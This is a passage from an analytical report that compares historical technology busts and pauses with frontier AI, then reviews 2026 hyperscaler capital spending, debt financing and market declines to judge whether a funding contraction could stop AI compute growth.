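| US nuclear construction | Rising costs, weak demand, later an accident | Orders fell from about 40 a year to none | About 30 years | In existing plants and abroad |
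| Human reproductive cloning | Ethical and safety objections | No confirmed births | Since 1997 | In animals and stem cells |

### The AI winters

AI research has had two long periods of reduced funding. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* dates them to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, though other accounts extend the second to 2000.

Before the first AI winter, leading researchers promised a great deal; Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. By the early 1970s machines were still far from that, and the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), began to cut its AI funding, according to a history in Technology's Stories. A 1969 law had also required the Pentagon to fund only research with a direct military purpose.

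Much of the damage to AI research in Britain came from a single review. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill to survey the field. His survey was published with several replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill thought that programs which handled toy problems would fail on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the AI pioneer John McCarthy pointed out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers, but large cuts still followed in Britain.

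One review could do this because AI had few sources of money. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) attributes the field's growth largely to public investment, with most of the US federal share coming from DARPA. Hardly anyone paid to use AI programs, so researchers had no revenue to fall back on when DARPA cut its funding.

The second AI winter began in the commercial market. Companies in the 1980s bought expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules taken from human specialists, and often ran them on expensive computers designed for the programming language Lisp. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run the same software for much less, and the Lisp machine market collapsed. In 1988 the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI. Senator notes in *Implications for AI Research* that AI busts hurt research funding as well as commercial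 investment.

Research continued through both AI winters. In 1989, for example, Yann LeCun's team at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits. But Lisp machines never came back, and expert systems never regained their place as the leading approach to AI. When funding returned, it went to other methods. A bust today could likewise end one approach while AI research continues.

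While AI was out of favor in the 1980s, its hardware kept improving because other industries were paying for faster computers. AI companies are now among the chip industry's largest customers, so a collapse in their spending would probably slow improvements in chips too.

### British railways after 1847

The railway bust has the best figures of these cases. Investment peaked in 1847 at £43.9 million, or 7.3% of British GDP, and fell to £9.9 million by 1851 (Odlyzko 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*). New projects had nearly stopped before then. Parliament authorized 4,538 miles of line in 1846 and only 8 miles in 1850.

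The railways themselves kept growing. Between 1847 and 1851 the network expanded from 3,945 to 6,890 miles and its yearly revenue rose from £8.4 million to £14.4 million. Companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it for none. Even in 1851, investment was about twice what it had been in 1844, before the mania took hold.

The delay was even clearer after an earlier railway boom, which ended in a panic in 1837. Investment rose from £6.0 million that year to £11.0 million in 1839 before declining. Some of the lines from that boom later did well, so people came to think that it had collapsed too early. Odlyzko believes this experience misled investors in the 1840s.

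Investors distrusted ordinary railway shares for more than a decade after the boom of the 1840s. Odlyzko (2024), in *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*, reports that these shares paid an average dividend of 1.83% in 1850, when investors had hoped for 10%. Investors then avoided the shares but kept buying railway bonds, which paid about 5% with almost no defaults, and hardly any British railway went bankrupt before 1866. The public still wanted railways, and in the 1860s contractors and financiers got around the distrust by using opaque new instruments to fund another boom, which added about as much track as the one in the 1840s.

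### Telecoms after 2000

During the telecom boom, internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but almost everyone believed it was doubling every 100 days, according to Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) also blames rapid changes in technology and regulation, which made the market very hard to forecast.

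About 95% of fiber-optic lines were idle by June 2001, according to the Deseret News article *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. The price of one type of ten-year line contract had fallen from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million. In *Remarks of Michael K. Powell* (2002), the chairman of the US telecom regulator cited nearly 500,000 lost jobs and a reported $2 trillion in lost market value. American carriers roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003.

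More than 60 telecom companies had gone bankrupt by 2002, according to *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* in Communications of the ACM, and companies laid comparatively little new fiber for most of the decade. In 2011 they installed 19 million miles of fiber in the US, the most since 2000.

The evidence is mixed for the common claim that the internet economy later grew on the idle fiber. Customers did start using some of it. The share of American academic institutions with a dark-fiber link to their internet provider rose from 29% in 2005 to 47% in 2011. Yet Communications of the ACM also reported that much of the old capacity was still unlit. In a mailing-list discussion among network operators, *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, one contributor had the impression that carriers never lit much of the fiber from around 2000 because better fiber became available. Some of them pulled the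 new fiber through empty conduits left over from the boom. If that was common, the conduits ended up being worth more than much of the original fiber.

### The same falls in AI spending

British railway investment fell by an average of 31% a year from 1847 to 1851, close to the yearly spending cut of about a third that would stop training compute from growing. A training budget that followed the same path would effectively halt scaling, because after four years it would buy only about 11% more compute, whereas the current trend would multiply compute 625-fold.

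The telecom bust was milder. If training budgets halved over three years, training compute would still grow by about 18% a year, a drastic slowdown from fivefold growth but not a halt.

Both calculations assume that chips would improve as fast in a bust as they do now, which is doubtful. But chip prices might collapse in a glut, as bandwidth prices did, and surviving companies could then buy more chips with the same money. They could also take over the hardware of failed rivals. After the telecom bust, Level 3 Communications bought the assets of several bankrupt competitors.

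### What a bust would leave behind

Rails and fiber lasted for decades after their first owners lost money on them. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar argues that AI chips have a useful life of only one to three years because of heavy use and better successors. Kshirsagar expects that in a 2027 bust, two-year-old H100s would be almost worthless and only the hyperscalers could afford to keep buying new chips. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) adds that used chips need power, cooling and expert staff, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies that would be trying to sell.

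In 2026, by contrast, rental prices for AI chips have risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Even the A100, a chip from 2020, rents for more than it did in January, according to figures from the investment firm a16z cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave, which rents out chips, has signed an A100 contract that runs into 2029.

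So one to three years looks too short as a technical limit on the chips' life. But these are prices during a shortage, and bandwidth was also expensive in 1999, before the telecom crash. A100s also stay in use partly because many older data halls can supply only about 20 kilowatts per rack, while a rack of Nvidia's current chips draws 120 or more. The owners of those halls have few better uses for the space.

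The hardware left after a bust would at least be fairly new. When the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of installed computing power is in chips less than a year old. Two years after sales stopped, those chips would still be under three years old. Even on Kshirsagar's estimate, surviving companies could therefore keep training at roughly the existing scale for about two years. After a longer bust, they would still have the buildings and power connections, but otherwise much less than the railways had in the 1850s.

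Kshirsagar suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could be the lasting asset instead. Published methods would also survive, and they don't wear out.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other used DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause tumors. The committee had no legal power, but researchers seem to have complied almost everywhere.

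The pause lasted about seven months. At a meeting in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, some 140 people, most of them scientists, agreed to replace it with containment rules that were stricter for experiments thought to be more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into detailed guidelines in 1976, which were binding on the researchers it funded. It began to relax them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen. A new company, Genentech, got bacteria to produce human insulin in 1978, and patients could buy it by the end of 1982.

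The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research is the nearest precedent for scientists stopping their own work, and it lasted only seven months. A freeze of that length in AI would leave training compute about 2.6 times below its trend, a gap that a compute overhang could soon close. Paul Berg and his colleagues also had little to lose by waiting, because none of them had a product on sale. Nor did the moratorium cover everyone who had a use for the science. The Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a large secret biological weapons program, at about the same time.

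### American nuclear power

US utilities had stopped ordering nuclear reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, although people often date the end of US nuclear construction to the accident. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

Slower growth in demand explains a large part of this. Electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, but after the 1973 oil crisis it grew less than half as fast. Utilities had ordered too many power stations, and they cancelled coal plants as well as reactors. Construction was also taking longer and costing more, and interest rates were rising.

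The effect of regulation on reactor orders is harder to separate from the effect of cost, because safety requirements caused some of the rise in cost. Regulators had been adding these requirements since before the Three Mile Island accident, partly because new reactors were much larger than the ones they had experience with. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licenses for about a year and ordered changes to plants under construction. That made a bad investment worse and probably helped keep new orders away, but orders had collapsed before the accident, so the Commission's response can't have caused the collapse.

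Even here, output kept rising for years. Utilities finished more than 40 reactors already under way, and American nuclear generation more than doubled between 1979 and 1990. But new construction didn't recover. The next reactors that a utility both ordered and completed, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024 at more than twice their original budget.

Reactors lost out where utilities had a cheaper way to make electricity, but buyers with no good alternative kept building them. France, which had little coal or gas of its own, built most of its more than 50 reactors after the oil crisis. The US Navy kept launching nuclear submarines throughout.

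### Human cloning

Scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. A Council of Europe protocol against it followed in 1998, and Britain passed a criminal ban in 2001. The US still has no federal statute against it, though several states do. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005.

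The halt on human cloning is the most durable among these cases, and the 2023 open letter calling on AI developers to pause cited it as a precedent. Nobody has shown that a cloned human has ever been born. But people gave up very little by not cloning humans. Dolly the sheep was the only success from 277 attempts, so cloning a child would have meant many failed pregnancies. Infertile couples already had other treatments, so there was almost no commercial demand for a method this risky.

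Work on the cloning technique continued. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the method used to create Dolly, and companies now clone pets. Also in 2018, He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, despite a similar international consensus against it, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The norm against reproductive cloning may have held partly because nobody with the skill to clone a human wanted to do it badly enough to break the norm.

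### What the lasting stops had in common

Five features could plausibly make a stop last. In the table, "yes" means that the feature was present.

| Feature | US nuclear | Human cloning | Railways | Telecoms | Recombinant DNA | AI winters | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No paying users | No | Nearly | No | No | Yes | First only | No |
| Cheap substitutes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Second only | Partly |
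| Few actors | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak military value | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Visible facilities | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |

The availability of cheap substitutes best fits the record of which technologies recovered. Substitutes were available in both lasting stops and for Lisp machines, which never returned even though AI did. Railways and telecoms recovered because people who wanted to travel fast or send data had no better alternative.

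The clearest substitute for frontier AI is cheaper AI. If customers decided that a model a year behind the frontier was good enough, companies might struggle to pay for ever larger training runs even as AI use kept growing. Of the patterns in these cases, this looks like the most realistic danger to scaling. It hasn't happened so far, and frontier companies would keep some of the revenue because they also sell smaller models.

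Unlike cloning and the AI of 1973, frontier AI has paying users, and CoreWeave's revenue more than doubled in the year to mid-2026. It is still unclear whether customers will pay enough. Railway shareholders did badly even though revenue rose every year of the bust.

The nuclear submarines and Biopreparat suggest that a lasting stop is much less likely when a technology has military value. Governments already treat AI as strategic. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* describes an American administration promising infrastructure for "global dominance" and Gulf states investing on a vast scale.

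The remaining two features, few actors and visible facilities, are the ones frontier AI clearly has, but they fit the historical record worst. A handful of laboratories paused recombinant DNA research and restarted within a year. The ban on cloning has held even though a cloning laboratory looks like any other. Both features probably matter more for whether a government could enforce a stop than for whether anyone would want it to last. They also apply better to large training runs than to research, since about half of the innovations Barnett studied would have been possible on eight chips.

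### How far the comparison can go

Seven cases can't establish which feature matters, especially since several features tend to occur together. Historians also remember these cases because they were dramatic. Technologies that quietly lost their funding and never recovered have left less of a record, so the list may make recovery look more common than it is. The Economist cites a broader academic study of 51 innovations from 1825 to 2000, of which 37 came with a financial bubble. Most of those bubbles did not stop the technology from spreading. But a study of innovations probably leaves out many ideas that failed early.

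Which precedent a person chooses also depends on what they already believe. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about whether AI will transform society are largely about how technology changes over time, rather than about the technology itself. Someone who expects AGI soon can cite the railways and call a bust a short interruption, while a skeptic can cite expert systems.

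Railways had no endpoint comparable to AGI, so a lost decade meant that investors lost money and travelers lost some convenience. For AI, the question is whether a halt would last longer than the remaining work on AGI would take. At the current rate of progress, a six-year halt, as long as either AI winter, would be a very long time, but one as short as the seven-month pause in recombinant-DNA research might hardly matter.

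AI systems now do part of the research on better AI, whereas none of the earlier technologies did much to develop its own successor. Computers come closest, since engineers use them to design chips, but people still did the research. Fiber left idle in 2001 was useless until somebody had data to send through it, but the owners of idle chips could use them to run AI agents that look for cheaper methods, which might shorten the bust that left the chips idle.

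## Financial records: how a funding contraction would reach the AI companies

For AI spending to fall as far as British railway spending did, the hyperscalers would have to cut back, because they do so much of the buying. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent $207 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. They planned to spend another $232 billion in the fourth quarter, and the total for the year could reach $740 billion. NDTV Profit puts the expected figure for 2027 above $1.04 trillion.

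These companies used to pay for data centers with cash from their operations and have plenty left over for shareholders. Most of them can't do that any more. In the table, free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex. The plans in the last column come from International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

| Company | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Capex plan for 2026 |
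|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8bn | −$33.5bn | about $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | +$18.6bn | $170–190bn |
| Meta | $35bn | −$2.1bn | $135–145bn |

A Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* adds Oracle, a software company that now builds data centers for AI customers. From January to September, the five companies' capex ($556.9 billion) exceeded their operating cash ($542.9 billion) for the first time since 2011. They have already made the easiest saving by cutting share buybacks 83%, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion.

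### Where the missing money comes from

Bonds are the largest outside source of funding. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank thinks AI companies will need still more in 2027.

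Some companies have also sold shares. Alphabet announced in June that it had raised $84.8 billion this way, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centers, went public the same month, and Anthropic followed in November.

Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the bond market, pays for some of the buildings. Meta raised $27 billion for its Hyperion site through a separate company set up with the lender Blue Owl Capital, according to the Business Times opinion piece *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*. In such deals, the separate company borrows the money and the hyperscaler supports it with a lease or a guarantee. This keeps the debt off the hyperscaler's balance sheet, but the hyperscaler still has to pay the rent.

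The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031. Commitments this large make a sudden stop less likely, since a company may owe much of the money even if it no longer wants the capacity. They would also make a bust more painful, because payments would still be due after revenue fell short of expectations.

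### What the hyperscalers could pay for alone

If these four companies had been unable to borrow, sell new shares or draw on savings in the third quarter, Amazon would have had to cut its capex by 44%, because its operations brought in about $42 billion. Alphabet would have had to cut by 18% and Meta by 6%, while Microsoft would not have had to cut. Together they would have spent about $163 billion instead of $207 billion, or 22% less.

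That is still 44% more than they spent in the same quarter of 2025. The calculation leaves out dividends, acquisitions and debts that fall due, which would reduce the amount available for chips, but it also leaves out cash reserves, which would increase it. Alphabet has been adding to its reserves. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, together more than four times its cash shortfall for the quarter.

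The gap will widen if the companies keep to their plans. According to *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026), an equity analyst told a conference in September that the four would spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. They are now on course to spend nearly $1.8 trillion by the end of 2027. Losing all outside money would then put their spending roughly a third below plan, though not necessarily below today's level.

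A closed bond market could therefore slow the hyperscalers considerably without stopping them. They would halt only if their operating cash also fell or their boards decided that AI was no longer worth the money. Either could happen. Google's search revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first, and some investors blame AI for drawing users away from search. AI-driven capex accounted for about two-thirds of US economic growth in the year to September, according to figures from the brokerage Jefferies reported by NDTV Profit. A deep cut in that spending would weaken the economy, so Amazon's shoppers and Google's and Meta's advertisers would spend less, leaving these companies with less cash for chips.

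Shareholders could force the decision sooner. In Bank of America's November survey, only 16% of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. But a chief executive who thinks the winner of the AI race takes most of the market may ignore shareholders for a long time.

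### Companies that depend on outside money

OpenAI, Oracle and CoreWeave have much less to fall back on. OpenAI loses billions of dollars a year, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Unless its revenue catches up, investors will have to cover the difference. Shares in the Japanese group SoftBank, one of its biggest investors, fell 14% in a single day in late November. In *AI stock rout deepens but damage is limited by afternoon bounce*, Chauhan linked the fall to fears that OpenAI would find it harder to raise money.

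Oracle depends heavily on OpenAI. It has about $664 billion of contracted future revenue, and a single agreement to supply OpenAI with computing power is worth around $300 billion. To serve such contracts, it plans capital spending of $90–95 billion in its 2027 fiscal year, up from about $56 billion, and wants to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders. If OpenAI couldn't pay and no longer needed the data centers, Oracle would still have the debt it took on to build them.

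CoreWeave's borrowing costs have risen as lenders lose confidence. According to *AI股全倒 CoreWeave重挫76%* (林, 2026), its revenue rose 168% in a year to $3.7 billion in the third quarter, and customers have signed up for more than $132 billion of future service, but it lost $709 million and owes an estimated $51–66 billion. When it enlarged a $3.1 billion financing in the autumn, the yield rose from 7.62% to 8.36%. That costs an extra $23 million a year, a small amount for a company of its size.

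The price of CoreWeave's bonds is more worrying. Its notes due in 2031, only seven months old, traded near 72 cents on the dollar on November 25, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing*. If CoreWeave repays them in full, a buyer at that price earns about 7 or 8% a year from the discount alone, on top of the interest. New unsecured lenders would probably want a similar return. Replacing $51 billion of debt at rates seven points higher would cost about $3.6 billion more a year, nearly three months' revenue. Loans usually keep their terms until they fall due, so the company wouldn't face that bill at once, but it would struggle to pay for new data centers.

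SpaceX may be the largest test of outside funding. It planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure is close to the $300 billion that Alphabet, which has a profitable advertising business, expects to spend. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that SpaceX borrowed $32 billion in November in an off-balance-sheet deal to obtain chips.

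Anthropic is in between. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its compute bill was reportedly set to double from around $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. Revenue at the May rate would be about $11 billion a quarter, enough to cover the second-quarter bill and leave around $5 billion for everything else. Epoch AI estimates that the compute bill will be nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, so Anthropic keeps that margin only if its revenue has kept growing. Of the two leading independent labs, Anthropic therefore looks better able to survive a bust, but it would still need outside money to keep multiplying its compute every year.

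### Suppliers that finance their customers

Nvidia sells most of its chips to companies that need to raise money to buy them, and it has started to supply some of the money. It has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which will fill its data centers with Nvidia chips. It has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of leases on a campus that will house those chips. Nvidia owns a stake in CoreWeave and has agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. Nvidia and two other chipmakers, AMD and Broadcom, support Meta's plan to issue $95 billion of securities.

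Critics call such deals circular because the money one company invests comes back to it as revenue. The Business Times argues that growth can look spectacular this way without proving that anyone outside the circle wants to pay. That is a fair criticism of the accounts, but the chips exist and OpenAI uses them. Nvidia exchanges cash for shares in a customer, which is a good trade if the customer succeeds.

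The danger for scaling is that Nvidia's losses would all come at once. If OpenAI failed to raise money, Nvidia's stake in it would lose value, Nvidia might have to pay the leases it guaranteed, and it would sell fewer chips just as CoreWeave had more capacity to hand back. Nvidia would then be poorly placed to rescue the next customer. Until then, its support keeps weak borrowers going after ordinary lenders have become nervous.

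Nvidia's own credit has also come into question, but over its governance. In November its board removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and soon reinstated him, and the rating agency S&P Global responded by putting the company's AA rating on negative watch. People on Wall Street call Nvidia the "central bank of AI", but its unstable board makes it a weak backstop.

### From dearer credit to less computing power

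At first, a funding contraction would limit new computing capacity but leave existing chips running. A company like CoreWeave signs a customer, borrows against the contract, buys chips and repays the loan from the customer's payments. If lenders want more interest than those payments can cover, the company stops signing new contracts but keeps serving existing ones. Data center developers who haven't started building lose their tenant or their loan and abandon the site. Larger companies may cancel leases on space they no longer expect to fill.

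Chip orders would fall next, but shipments would not drop until the backlog of orders was gone. The shortage of computing power would appear one to two years after credit tightened, when the data centers that were never started would have opened.

Only the earliest of these steps is visible so far. The Bank of England reports that some private credit funds have become more selective about the data centers they finance, and that trouble at one company can make loans harder to get for similar projects. Spending on chips and construction shows no sign of a contraction. By PYMNTS' count, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion in their most recent quarter, more than double the figure from a year earlier.

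The delay matters a great deal for AGI. If orders had collapsed in December 2026, compute would have grown almost normally until late 2027, and the full effect might not have come until late 2028. By then, at the pace METR has measured, public models would be completing tasks that take a skilled person about a year.

### How far spending would have to fall

Cheaper chips partly offset a cut in capex, as they do a cut in a training budget. At the current 1.49-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar, the computing power the four hyperscalers add each year would stop growing in 2027 only if their capex fell by a third, to about $497 billion. Even then, their total computing power would keep growing, because the new chips would add to those already installed.

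The stock of computing power shrinks only when companies retire more than they add. Suppose that every chip works for five years and that companies have added 2.5 times as much capacity each year as the year before, roughly the rate at which chip sales have grown since 2024. The chips due to retire in 2027, bought when the industry was much smaller, would equal only about 2.6% of the capacity added in 2026. Spending would have to fall by 98% before the stock shrank.

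The table applies these assumptions to several levels of spending in 2027, treating all capex as if it were spent on chips that begin operating that year.

| Capex in 2027 | Change from 2026 | Capacity added, compared with 2026 | Total stock, compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.04tn (expected) | +41% | 2.1× | 2.3× |
| $740bn | none | 1.5× | 1.9× |
| $497bn | −33% | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| $370bn | −50% | 0.75× | 1.4× |
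| $74bn | −90% | 0.15× | 1.1× |
| $13bn | −98% | 0.03× | 1.0× |

These figures depend a lot on how long chips last. The Business Times suggests that a chip may cover its costs for only two to five years. The stock of chips would start to shrink after an 89% cut if chips last three years, and after a 73% cut if they last two.

A bust could also last longer than a year. If spending fell by a third every year for four years, it would end up about 80% lower, slightly worse than the railway collapse. The amount of computing capacity added each year would stay flat. If chips lasted five years, total capacity would triple over those four years and then stop growing, whereas the 2.5-fold yearly trend would have multiplied it by 39. Frontier training runs might keep growing for a while by using a larger share of total capacity, but far more slowly than fivefold a year.

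The figure of 1.49 is uncertain. Epoch AI's analysis of the labs' compute uses a historical gain of only about 30% a year, at which a 23% cut in spending would stop additions from growing. Component prices can also rise. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned 2026 capex to more expensive memory and other components, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion*. Part of the recent growth in spending has therefore bought no extra capacity. Those prices would probably fall in a bust, and the same budget would then buy more capacity.

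### Why the leading labs might rent more cheaply

AI labs mostly rent their chips, so a growing stock of chips helps them only if they can get access to it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Even together with xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the frontier teams at Google and Meta, they probably used less than half. Smaller developers, advertising and recommendation systems, open-weight models, and AI tools for images or biology used some of the rest.

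If many of those users cut back, the owners would have idle chips and rents would fall, so a lab with money could expand quickly. Suppose the world's stock of compute grew 1.6-fold in a year, as it would after a one-third cut in spending, and OpenAI and Anthropic doubled their share from 20% to 40%. Their compute would grow 3.2-fold, not far short of the fourfold growth that OpenAI achieved in each of the two years to the end of 2025. They could double their share only twice, because the second doubling would bring it to 80%.

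This depends on the labs keeping their own funding, and they may be the first to lose it. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of this year's tight supply and the rise of about 30% in chip rental prices. If rental prices collapsed, it might be because those two had stopped renting. They also have long contracts at boom-time prices. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data center and part of its successor, and cheaper chips elsewhere wouldn't reduce that bill.

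Google DeepMind is less exposed to a funding contraction than OpenAI. Alphabet owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and DeepMind probably used slightly less than half of it. Much of the rest serves cloud customers. If those customers left, Alphabet could give their chips to DeepMind without raising money from investors. A bust that ruined OpenAI might therefore leave Google with more compute for its largest training run than it would otherwise have had, and scaling would continue there.

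AI labs have less and less room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs that start with 20% of that compute and grow fourfold a year, while the total grows threefold, reach about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. A contraction in 2030 would therefore affect them much more directly than one in 2027.

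### Whether revenue can catch up with spending

Investors will keep funding this spending only if they expect revenue from customers to cover it eventually, and so far that revenue is far too low. Microsoft and Amazon, the only hyperscalers that disclose their AI revenue, report $60–70 billion a year between them, while their capex for 2026 is about $400 billion. The Business Times cites estimates that the industry would need about $2.5 trillion a year in AI income to cover current and planned capex.

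Comparing one year's revenue with one year's capex overstates the gap, because chips generate revenue for several years. Spread over five years, $400 billion comes to $80 billion a year, or $200 billion a year if spread over two. Even over five years, current AI revenue is less than the annual cost of a single year's purchases, before counting electricity and staff. However, many of the chips bought in 2026 have barely begun to generate revenue.

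Cloud revenue is growing fast enough to make the optimistic case credible. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion, and its profit margin widened to 36.2%. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% to $46 billion. Microsoft's Azure grew 48%, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Microsoft said in the spring that it would be short of chips and storage through at least the end of 2026, so customers were waiting for capacity. Luke Lango, an independent analyst, described Alphabet's difficulty as "a 'how do we pay for it' problem".

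Signed contracts look even better than current sales. In the spring, Google Cloud had a backlog of $460 billion, Amazon $364 billion and Microsoft $625 billion. But a backlog is worth only what customers can pay, and some of the largest contracts are with AI labs. Amazon's figure doesn't yet include a $100 billion agreement with Anthropic. These orders are evidence that the labs want compute, but much weaker evidence that customers such as banks and hospitals will eventually pay for it.

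Reports conflict on what those ordinary customers are doing. Hindustan Times' *Google, Microsoft, Amazon face investor pressure to justify massive AI spending* reports that businesses are choosing cheaper models and slowing their spending on AI use. Judging by the historical cases, a switch to cheaper AI is also the main danger. But when PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, none planned to cut the AI budget. The survey ran between May and July, before the autumn's doubts, and companies can move to cheaper models without cutting their AI budgets.

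Trouble could start even if spending doesn't fall. Lenders have financed data centers on forecasts that assume continued rapid growth, and borrowers owe fixed interest and rent even if growth slows. If capex leveled off at $740 billion, chipmakers' sales would stop growing and their shares would probably drop sharply. That would be a financial crisis for some companies, but by the calculation above, the world's AI compute would still almost double in a year.

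### The market falls of autumn 2026

The doubts appeared in the debt markets before they appeared in most share prices. Credit default swaps insure a lender against a borrower's failure to pay. Weekly trading in swaps on seven AI-linked companies rose from an average of $2 billion in July to more than $9 billion in September. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index still set a record on October 6.

In the month to October 23, the main index of chip companies fell 14% and CoreWeave's shares fell more than 38%. When the hyperscalers reported quarterly results at the end of October, their combined market value fell by almost $900 billion. Alphabet accounted for more than half of that loss, even though its results showed that cloud revenue had doubled.

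Politics made the sell-off worse. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% after American voters backed local limits on data centers in the midterm elections. By November 19, CoreWeave had fallen 76% from its peak, Oracle 68% and Nvidia 39%, and the companies with the most debt had generally lost the most. This pattern suggests that investors were worried about which companies could pay their debts, as well as whether AI would be useful.

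Bond investors have been slower than shareholders to regain confidence. When Huang returned to Nvidia on November 23, its shares jumped, but the extra yield lenders demand from ordinary companies barely moved. It kept rising for Oracle and SpaceX. Two days later, Anthropic's newly listed shares fell as much as 11% below their initial price but almost recovered by the end of the day. On December 4, CoreWeave fell another 12% and Oracle 9%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes*.

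Christopher Wood, a strategist at Jefferies, thinks the investment boom may be at its peak and could end much sooner than most people expect. He points to wider yield gaps on bonds from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, to CoreWeave's more expensive debt, and to weak cash flow. These are good reasons to think money is getting harder to raise, but all four hyperscalers still spent more in the September quarter.

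The Bank of England's warning on November 26 was mainly about the danger an AI bust would pose to the financial system. It worried that complex, opaque borrowing would spread losses from one company to others. The Bank still thought share prices looked "stretched" on some measures, but it judged that damage to other markets had been limited so far, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. It also noted that the same borrowing may be pushing up interest rates around the world, which could be making the AI boom more expensive to finance.

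Spending plans have hardly changed. In the spring the four hyperscalers planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, and by late October the figure was as high as $740 billion. Alphabet had raised its range by $15 billion and Meta had raised the bottom of its range by $10 billion. Microsoft cut its plan from about $190 billion to an estimated $175 billion, but probably not because of a shortage of finance, since it is the only one of the four that still covers its capex from its own cash. For 2027, the usual estimate is $1.04 trillion, and Bank of America's is up to $1.163 trillion.

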